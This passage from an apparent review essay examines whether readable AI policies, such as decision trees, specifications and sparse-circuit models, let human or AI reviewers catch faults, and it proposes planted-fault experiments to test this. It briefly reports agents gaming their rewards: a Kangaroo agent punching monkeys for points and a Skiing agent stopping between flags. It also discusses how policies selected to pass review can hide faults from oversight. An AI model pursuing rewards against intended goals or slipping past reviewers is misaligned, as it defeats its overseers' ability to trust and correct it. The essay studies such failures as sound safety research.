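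One participant used a better method. They imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and asked whether the specification would allow it. This directs the search towards a counterexample, and a single one is enough to show that the specification doesn't prevent capture.

The rise from 45% correct in the first experiment to 65% in the second does not show that people improved, because the second experiment offered two answers instead of three, used a different game and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), and excluded eight people who gave up. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100% gives 18% and 30%. This narrows the gap but adjusts only for the number of answers. The tendency to approve may not be universal, since in the second experiment people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications.

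Both results are too low for a safety check. Someone who is right 65% of the time misjudges about one specification in three, even in toy games where everyone knew exactly what counted as winning.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The best-known evidence in favour of readable policies comes from Delfosse and colleagues, who discovered a fault in an agent that played Pong well. The agent was one of their SCoBots, the concept bottleneck agents that pick actions with a decision tree. The discovery happened as follows:

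1. The researchers looked at the path that the tree followed in one state of the game. It compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.
2. They examined the opponent's movements and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.
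3. They ran the agent in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. They also used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

Reading the tree suggested that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, and playing the altered game confirmed it. A path through the tree shows only what the policy tests in one state, so it could not show how much the agent depended on the opponent overall. Ordinary play could not show this either, because when the paddle and ball move together, an agent that follows the paddle behaves almost identically to one that follows the ball.

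The researchers then ran the same test on ordinary neural networks, which failed just as badly. Saliency maps of these networks had raised no concern because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. The tree was more useful because it showed which comparison the agent was making, while the maps showed only that all three objects mattered.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This is a success for a readable policy, and the fault is the kind that a safety review should find.

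It is also a single case with no comparison group, and the people who read the tree had built the system. A researcher without the tree could have found the same fault by hiding each moving object in turn, which takes three experiments in Pong. The tree would be more useful in a game like Seaquest, which has far more things to alter, but it would probably also be harder to read.

Other faults reported in the same paper could be found by watching the agents play, without reading their policies. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but the agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because that earned more points. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward meant to draw the agent between pairs of flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a further reward for speed. Reading the policy is therefore most useful when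 a fault stays hidden in ordinary play until something changes, as in Pong.

### Editing a program by hand

A more demanding test of understanding is to change a policy and get the intended result. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues distilled oblique trees for Atari games using a system called INTERPRETER, which prints each tree as a Python program. They edited some of these programs by hand.

One of the Pong program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle (`Enemy.y`), which the researchers replaced with the height of the ball (`Ball.y`). Without retraining, the program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer lost its ability when the opponent stood still. In Seaquest, the original program rarely brought rescued divers to the surface, because the game's reward gave it no incentive to. The researchers added an instruction at the top of the program that sends the submarine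 up when a diver is present. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

These edits are better evidence than a rating, because a misunderstanding would probably have shown when the program ran. But the researchers made the edits themselves, and they already knew about the fault in Pong. Delfosse was a lead author of both papers. An outsider would have had to notice that one mention of the opponent was a problem, in a program that uses action names like `LEFT` and `RIGHT` even though the paddle moves only up and down.

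The Seaquest edit also required little understanding of the learned policy. The new instruction comes before the rest of the program and overrides it, so its author could have written it without reading the rest. The same instruction could be placed before a neural network. The author did need to know what `diver_0` means. The edit makes sense if `diver_0` is a diver already on board, but if it were a diver still in the water, the submarine would leave without it.

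One case involved an outside expert. INTERPRETER produced a program that chose exactly the same actions as a human rule for fertilising maize, which gives three doses of fertiliser, 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. A specialist from an international agricultural research organisation confirmed that the inputs the program relied on most agreed with agronomic principles. This check is weaker than it may appear, because some of the program's tests subtract the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, or the plant's biomass from the nitrogen, and it is hard to see what either difference means. A reader would have trouble recovering the original rule from the program, even though the rule fits in one sentence.

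Kohler and colleagues also recruited 19 machine-learning practitioners, who looked at four kinds of policy for Pong and rated each from 0 to 10 for explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings. However, the questionnaire included the statement "You do not have to carefully read them," and nobody had to correct anything, so the ratings reflect only how correctable the programs looked. An experimenter could test correctability by giving outsiders a faulty program to repair and comparing them with people who have only watched the agent play.

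### Naming the agent's goal

An agent's individual actions can all look reasonable while it pursues the wrong goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people recognise the goal. They trained four neural network agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

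| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Participants' rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Map of the most influential parts of the screen | 22.5 | 3.23 |

Only with the video did participants do much better than guessing for all four goals. With the reward forecast, they did well for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. For the other three goals, their accuracy with the forecast was close to chance.

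Participants felt they understood the sentence about the next action nearly as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often from the sentence. When they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the video, more confident answers were generally more accurate.

All four explanations were post hoc accounts of neural networks, so the low scores are not evidence against readable policies. But they suggest that people struggle to infer an agent's goal from information about a single action, which is what a reader gets from tracing a tree. The same design would work well for readable policies. An experimenter could train four trees with different rewards, give each participant one, and ask what the agent's goal is. The most useful comparison would be with a video of the agent, since Towers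 and colleagues found that people did best when they could watch it.

### Doing better after seeing the rules

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard that tests whether a system improves people's performance, rather than asking them whether they understand it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises his three levels of machine learning. A weak system gets better at its task with more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong system must also teach its rules to people, so that they perform better than they would after studying only the training data. Researchers can show that a system is strong by printing a learned rule, but they need an experiment to show that it is ultra-strong.

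Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the criterion into a number:

effect = accuracy after studying examples and learned rules − accuracy after studying examples alone

The rules helped if the effect is positive and did harm if it is negative. To measure it, the team used a program that learns logical rules for winning noughts and crosses. They found no consistent effect in three initial trials, with university students, schoolchildren and online workers. The researchers thought that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players occupy territories on three islands and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but few people would recognise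 the Island Game as noughts and crosses.

The rules for winning refer to pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player wins in one move by completing a line. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. This works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The rule for winning in three moves combines several such conditions and refers back to the rule for winning in two.

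Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During practice, everyone saw the correct moves, and half also saw written and visual explanations based on the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference for wins in one. For wins in three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005).

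The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because there are three kinds of question, a standard correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Of the two effects, only the harmful one is significant at that threshold.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the answer directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, since it just restates the problem. To express the first condition, they count the possible sets of rules among which a learner has to search:

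B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. With the study's values of m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are 1,024 possibilities for two rules, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven. Based on participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online workers seemed to manage two rules, and a group of university students seemed to manage four. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, so people may have learned only part of it and applied that part wrongly.

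This explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment that those limits are meant to explain. It still needs to be tested by predicting in advance which rules will be harmful. The harm matters for readable policies because authors often assume that showing people the rules cannot do any.

The criterion is also limited as a safety test because it measures whether people learn to do the task well, which makes sense when the policy is good. People who learned to play Pong from the faulty tree of Delfosse and colleagues might improve, and so score well on the criterion, while picking up the habit of watching the opponent's paddle. For a safety review, they would need to notice that this habit is bad.

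### Explanations written by language models

Experts had to prepare templates for turning rules into English to produce the explanations in the Island Game. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this with a system called LENS. It learns logical rules from examples, has language models explain the code, and has another model combine their explanations into one.

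Participants learned how to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the possible locations of the fault in half. If there are eight equally likely locations, a test that separates four from the other four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits. Participants then had to use this strategy to find faults in circuits, blockages in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

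Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 received explanations from LENS and 42 received short explanations written by experts. In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings, so neither the LENS explanations nor the expert ones met the ultra-strong criterion.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, however, those with expert explanations chose better circuit tests than those with none (d = 1.08) or those with explanations from LENS (d = 0.97). The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the groups were small, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment than as a result.

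Language models had rated the explanations from LENS above the templates from earlier experiments, including the Island Game templates. The templates had apparently helped people with at least one kind of question, but the LENS explanations did not measurably help anyone. Some other highly rated explanations were wrong about the strategy because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues suspect that the models wrote too much and that the judging models did not penalise this enough. The researchers used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may explain better. The experiment still shows why a high rating from a language model cannot replace a test with people.

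### Proving a property instead

People may be bad at considering every possibility, but a computer can do this for them. Given a precise statement about a policy, a solver either proves that the statement holds in every case it covers or, ideally, finds a case where it fails. Trees suit this well because their tests are simple comparisons. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* reports that checking the tree that got a perfect score in Atari Pong took under three seconds. The paper also reports a tree with 9,757 nodes for another task. Nobody could read a tree that large, but that alone would not prevent a solver from analysing it.

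A proof covers only what its statement includes. For the pole task, the paper uses a polynomial approximation of the physics to prove that a tree keeps the pole stable near upright. The guarantee applies to states in which all four numbers are between −0.03 and 0.03. The standard simulator starts each episode with all four numbers chosen at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so only about 13% of starts (0.6^4) fall within the guaranteed range, although the proof may cover some states outside it.

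The proved statement can also be the wrong one. Suppose a solver proved that the Pong agent of Delfosse and colleagues returns every ball whenever the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Even if the proof were correct, the agent would still fail against an opponent that stands still. Someone has to notice that the assumption about the opponent is unsafe. Hurley and colleagues describe this as the difference between verification, which shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which shows that the requirements are what people want. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

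A solver could have answered the questions that participants got wrong in both temporal-logic experiments, because winning had an exact definition, which the researchers needed to mark the answers. In practice, human judgement matters most where nobody has written such a definition, as with an instruction to watch out for nearby cyclists. Formal proofs therefore don't remove the need for human judgement, but they can change what people have to judge. For example, a requirement that a car never comes within a metre of a cyclist is much shorter than the policy that drives the car. But engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, and Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve such statements without noticing what they allow.

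Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could search for behaviour that only just satisfies a specification, such as a path that passes as close to the opponent as the rules permit, and show it to a person. The person would then have to judge only that path, without imagining all the others. The researchers did not test this idea, so it is not clear whether people would reject more unsafe specifications or would approve these paths too.

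## What alignment work should demand

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. A readable policy could help because a reviewer can consider situations that no test has produced. If an agent does something harmful in one episode out of a million, ordinary tests will probably miss it. But if the agent's program contains the line "if the altitude reading is exactly 0.7312, shut down the engine", a reviewer can object to it no matter how rarely it runs.

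To use this advantage, the reviewer has to check every branch, including those for situations that seem unlikely. They also have to recognise a wrong goal, which is difficult because a policy usually specifies actions but not their purpose. To notice that the grid-world tree of Marton and colleagues was not tracking the goal, a reader had to ask what it would do if the goal moved.

Reviewers must still be able to catch a policy's faults after training has favoured policies that look good. If a developer revises a policy until a reviewer approves it, the revisions remove the faults the reviewer can see and leave the rest. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a certain fault, and each revision rewrites the rules without removing it. If the reviews are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions gets through, and automatic training can produce thousands of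 versions. A reviewer's record with ordinary policies is therefore a poor guide to how they will do with policies selected for looking good.

### Tests with people and proofs about form

Suh, Siu, Pičulin and their colleagues want researchers to test claims about human understanding on people. Their best argument is that intuition has been a poor guide. Researchers had called temporal logic interpretable, for example, before Siu and colleagues found that people misjudged more than half of the cases. But user studies are noisy, and their results depend on who takes part. They also can't establish some things, such as whether a printed tree controls the agent, which a programmer can find out from the code.

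Barbiero and colleagues argue that formal properties need no user study. They distinguish three kinds of claim that evidence could refute:

- Analytical claims state that a model satisfies a formal condition, such as giving the same output whenever its concepts have the same values. One violation refutes them.
- Empirical claims state that models of a certain form can't do a certain task. A benchmark can refute them.
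- Epistemic claims state that a person can correctly predict or change the model's behaviour on new inputs. Refuting them takes a user study.

Both camps therefore agree that "people can predict this policy" is a claim to test on people. They disagree about how much of interpretability such claims cover. Barbiero and colleagues start with premises about the reader, and whether a model meets them is then a mathematical question. One premise is that the model combines concepts only in ways the reader can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions clearly violates it, but only experiments can show where to set the limit. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues struggled even with short specifications.

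Formal tests also require someone to judge which results matter for the intended use. Barbiero and colleagues compared four designs for language models that work through named concepts, including Steerling's. When they changed concepts and measured the average effect on the next word, Steerling's design had the weakest effect. But it had the sharpest contrast when they switched a group of related concepts off and on and measured the probability of the words associated with that group.

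In their comparison of methods, decision trees fail all three formal conditions, because reading a tree requires assuming what its inputs mean. That seems too harsh for tasks where a simulator supplies accurately named inputs.

### Judging a method by what people can do with it

Rudin prefers interpretable models to explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions because an explanation can be unfaithful to what the model computes, and newer evidence supports this concern. Cross-layer transcoders approximate a language model's internal computation in a more readable form so that researchers can trace how it reached an output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose real computation the researchers knew. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid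 how it worked.

Nobody knows how to build an interpretable version of many modern models. Rudin accepts this in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper co-written with Moshkovitz, Srinivas and others (2026). The paper defines interpretable models as having explicit decision logic of "human-scale complexity". A tree with 9,757 nodes would presumably not qualify, and deciding whether a tree with 50 nodes does would require evidence about people. Rudin's preference is a good reason to want an interpretable model, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model is interpretable.

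Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and should state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues include the same demand in a checklist for papers. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would refute "this policy is interpretable by construction", but "programmers who study this tree for ten minutes will predict at least 90% of its actions" could easily turn out to be false. Even so, a falsifiable claim can still be of little use. Anyone can check whether a tree has fewer than 50 nodes, and the answer may be irrelevant to whether people can review the tree.

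Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, judge research by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely a paper specifies the action and how well someone has tested it. They also object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. In a benchmark they cite, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat properties such as sparsity as hypotheses about what helps with a particular task, and to test them on that task.

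One objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't demand immediate applications from every paper. Safety review poses a further problem, because a reviewer who reads a dangerous policy and approves it has also acted on what they read, and the mistake may not come to light until a rare situation triggers the dangerous behavior. People's impressions of usefulness are also weak evidence. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 26 said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 15 reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

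### A graded standard

These positions conflict less if the evidence required depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that a method produces short programs should not have to run a study with human participants. But a company that wants to deploy a robot because an engineer has read its policy should have to show that engineers who read such policies catch faults in them.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it |
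|---|---|---|
| "Readable text" | The policies from all training runs, with the largest printed in full, and a statement of who the readers are | The intended readers can't get through the largest policy in the time they would have |
| "Faithful" | Results with the printed text in control of the agent, or, if it only explains a network, agreement with the network in unfamiliar and dangerous states; tests of whether inputs mean what their names say | The text and the agent choose different actions, or an input carries information that its name leaves out |
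| "Predictable" | Intended readers predict actions from every branch of the largest policy, and do better than people who see only the state | People with no policy, or with a scrambled one, predict just as well |
| "Safe to approve after reading" | All of the above, and readers find planted faults more often than people who can only run the agent | Readers miss more faults than the use can tolerate, or do no better than the people without the policy |

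Many papers could meet this standard immediately by claiming less. "Our method produces trees of at most 50 nodes that control the agent" is a respectable result, and it doesn't imply anything untested about people.

If readers can understand trees only up to a certain size, researchers can limit the claim to that size and report how often the method produces larger trees.

An experiment with planted faults could work as follows:

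1. One team trains policies with the method under test, including any step that selects them for simplicity or for a reviewer's approval.
2. The team gives half of the policies a fault, such as a reversed condition, a harmful branch for a rare situation, or training on the wrong reward. It checks that the faulty policies still do well in ordinary episodes.
3. Reviewers from outside the team receive each policy and a simulator in which they can run it. A black-box group receives only the simulator and has the same amount of time.
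4. Everyone approves or rejects each policy and explains what is wrong with the ones they reject.

A test of reviewers needs sound policies as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It also needs varied faults, because a harmful line inserted by hand may look out of place, whereas a wrong reward can affect the whole policy without making any line look suspicious.

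The black-box group is needed because people can find many faults, including the one in the Pong agent, without reading the policy. The readers should have the simulator too, so they can confirm what they suspect. If both groups catch the same share of faults, the readable form has not helped with safety, and any performance the developers gave up for it was wasted.

Even if reviewers find all of 30 independent planted faults, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the detection rate for such faults is at least about 90%. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to find all of 299 faults. People can hardly review that many policies carefully, so when a single missed fault could be catastrophic, developers will also need proofs, monitoring or limits on what the agent can do.

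### Four cases

VIPER meets the standard for "faithful" in its main use, because the distilled tree replaces the network and the researchers measured the tree's own return. Its larger trees would not qualify as readable text. Nobody tested whether people could predict what even the 31-node tree for toy Pong would do, and a solver rather than a reader found its fault. The evidence supports approving a VIPER tree for properties that a solver has proved, and this approval doesn't require anyone to read the tree.

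The game-playing programs that Bashir and colleagues scored with LINT control their agents, so each program is the policy. A high LINT score supports only the claim that GPT-4 could explain the program well enough for another copy of GPT-4 to imitate it. It does not establish that people can predict the program's actions, and it is even weaker grounds for approving the program, because one of the printed explanations left out an instruction to attack.

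SCoBots come closest to the last row of the table, because reading a tree helped their developers find a real fault. But nobody knows how many other faults the same readers would have missed, or how well outsiders would have done. The missing experiment is fairly small. One group of outsiders would use the trees to look for faults in several SCoBots, some of them faulty, and a comparison group would examine the same agents without the trees.

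*ReShap* promises the most relative to its evidence, claiming to ensure "transparency without sacrificing performance". Its trees copy the original network imperfectly, and it prints shortened versions of the trees it tests. It also computes SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision by averaging the effect of adding that feature to different sets of others. *ReShap* says these values help make the trees human-readable, but its algorithm computes them for the original network. A tree can agree with the network while using different features, so the values may not describe the tree. Even if they did, in the Atari games they would tell the reader only that, say, feature 13 had mattered. The evidence supports the more modest claim that small models can imitate some of these networks' decisions well enough to play.

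### What the tests would cost

Simple experiments with people are not expensive. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer, about $565 in total, not counting any fixed pay or the researchers' time. Experiments with skilled reviewers cost far more. If twenty engineers each spent two days on planted faults, the experiment would take 40 working days, which is a lot for a paper about a new way to train trees.

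The graded standard requires this of such a paper only if the paper claims that people can approve policies by reading them. For a company that intends to rely on a reader as a safeguard, 40 days is a modest amount of time. Developers can also save time by testing a proxy against people once and then using the proxy. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend proxies as a complement to human tests, not a replacement. Once training starts to reward the proxy, someone has to repeat the comparison with people.

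### From small policies to large models

A more serious objection is that a tree for Pong reveals little about large language models, the systems that worry alignment researchers most. The best evidence on whether the approach could extend to them comes from weight-sparse transformers. Transformers are the neural networks behind most language models. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others.

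In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to write Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

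The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and nine connections. It works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. That value determines which mark the model writes.

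A more impressive result came from a circuit for closing lists, which estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0, two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2. Two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the mechanism revealed a fault in the complete model, much as reading a tree did in Pong.

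"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" interprets only three circuits in detail. The researchers chose them because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They acknowledge that small circuits are only a proxy for human understanding. They also began each search with a task they already knew. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task, which a safety reviewer looking for unknown harmful behaviour would not have.

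*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the small circuits on simple English sentences and found reasons to distrust them. The pruning procedure also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit achieved over 95% accuracy with about 30 units, compared with around ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some units also responded to different things after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the pruned circuit.

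In another test, Drori found a problem like that of distilled trees that fail in unfamiliar states. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits apparently chose the opposite of the second name's gender, a rule the full model can't have relied on.

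Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. Drori's experiments also differed from OpenAI's by mostly setting removed units to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. The successful prediction about long lists remains good evidence for that circuit because it held in the unpruned model. Small, tidy circuits need tests of this kind to meet the standard for "faithful".

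A newer design limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block can be active at a time. A language model described 100 of these neurons, then used only the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would respond to new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so the improvement came from the sparsity. Papers on readable policies usually lack this kind of baseline.

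All of these models are far smaller than leading language models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is challenging. Gao has since written, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to train a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. In a comment on Gao's announcement of the original paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues hope to build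 sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train sparse counterparts of existing models for narrow topics such as deception.

Models built around named concepts have grown much larger. Madsen and colleagues found that their concept layer slightly reduced performance for a given amount of computing power, and that this effect did not grow with scale. The layer accounts for 4% of the weights in their 8-billion-parameter model. But they promise only that users can ask certain questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word, and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The answers to those questions may not be enough to rule out a hidden goal.

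Small policies are much better at showing where an approach fails than at showing that it will work for large models. If people approve unsafe specifications of 50 symbols, there is little reason to expect them to do better with circuits of thousands of units. Success with a small tree is weaker evidence, because a large model may have no short description to read. Researchers can still use the same method of testing on large models. They can plant a fault in a language model, give one group the circuit or the concepts, and find out whether that group does better than people who can only talk to the model.

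### When the reader is an AI

Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. If AI systems will interpret the circuits, asking whether humans can follow a policy may seem pointless. Barbiero and colleagues explicitly allow the intended reader to be another AI.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, show how to test such a reader. They start from single weights, so nobody has to name a behaviour in advance:

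1. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the affected passages and proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.
3. They restore the weight only where a rule applies, and then only where it does not. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It also has to apply to no more than half of the text.
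4. They repeat the test on text that Gemini has not seen.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights for which a rule passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

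On the original text, Pythia appears about a third as interpretable as OpenAI's model, but on the strictest test it is closer to one-fortieth. Most of the apparent explanations for Pythia's weights were patterns in the text that Gemini happened to read. Because the researchers check each rule by intervening on the model, they reject plausible but wrong descriptions that might have passed if another language model had simply rated them.

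The results are also a reason for caution in approving models. Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Many of those weights hardly affect the output, but only about a quarter of the weights with large effects have a reliable description. Each rule also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does in those cases. Such partial coverage can't show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues consider verifying that absence a largely unsolved problem.

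An AI reader weakens the case for keeping policies small, since it may cope with a 10,000-line program that no person would finish. It doesn't change whether the displayed policy is the one that acts or whether its inputs are named accurately. It also makes the experiment with planted faults much easier, because an AI can review thousands of policies. Researchers could plant the 299 faults needed to support a detection rate of 99%, and include versions with neutral names to check that the AI follows the rules instead of guessing from the labels.

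Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each new reader, and again if training has rewarded policies that this reader approves. They should be particularly careful when the same AI model writes and reviews the policy, because it may overlook the same problems both times. People would still be responsible for deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable, so the test should also give them the AI's report on a faulty policy and record whether they reject the policy.
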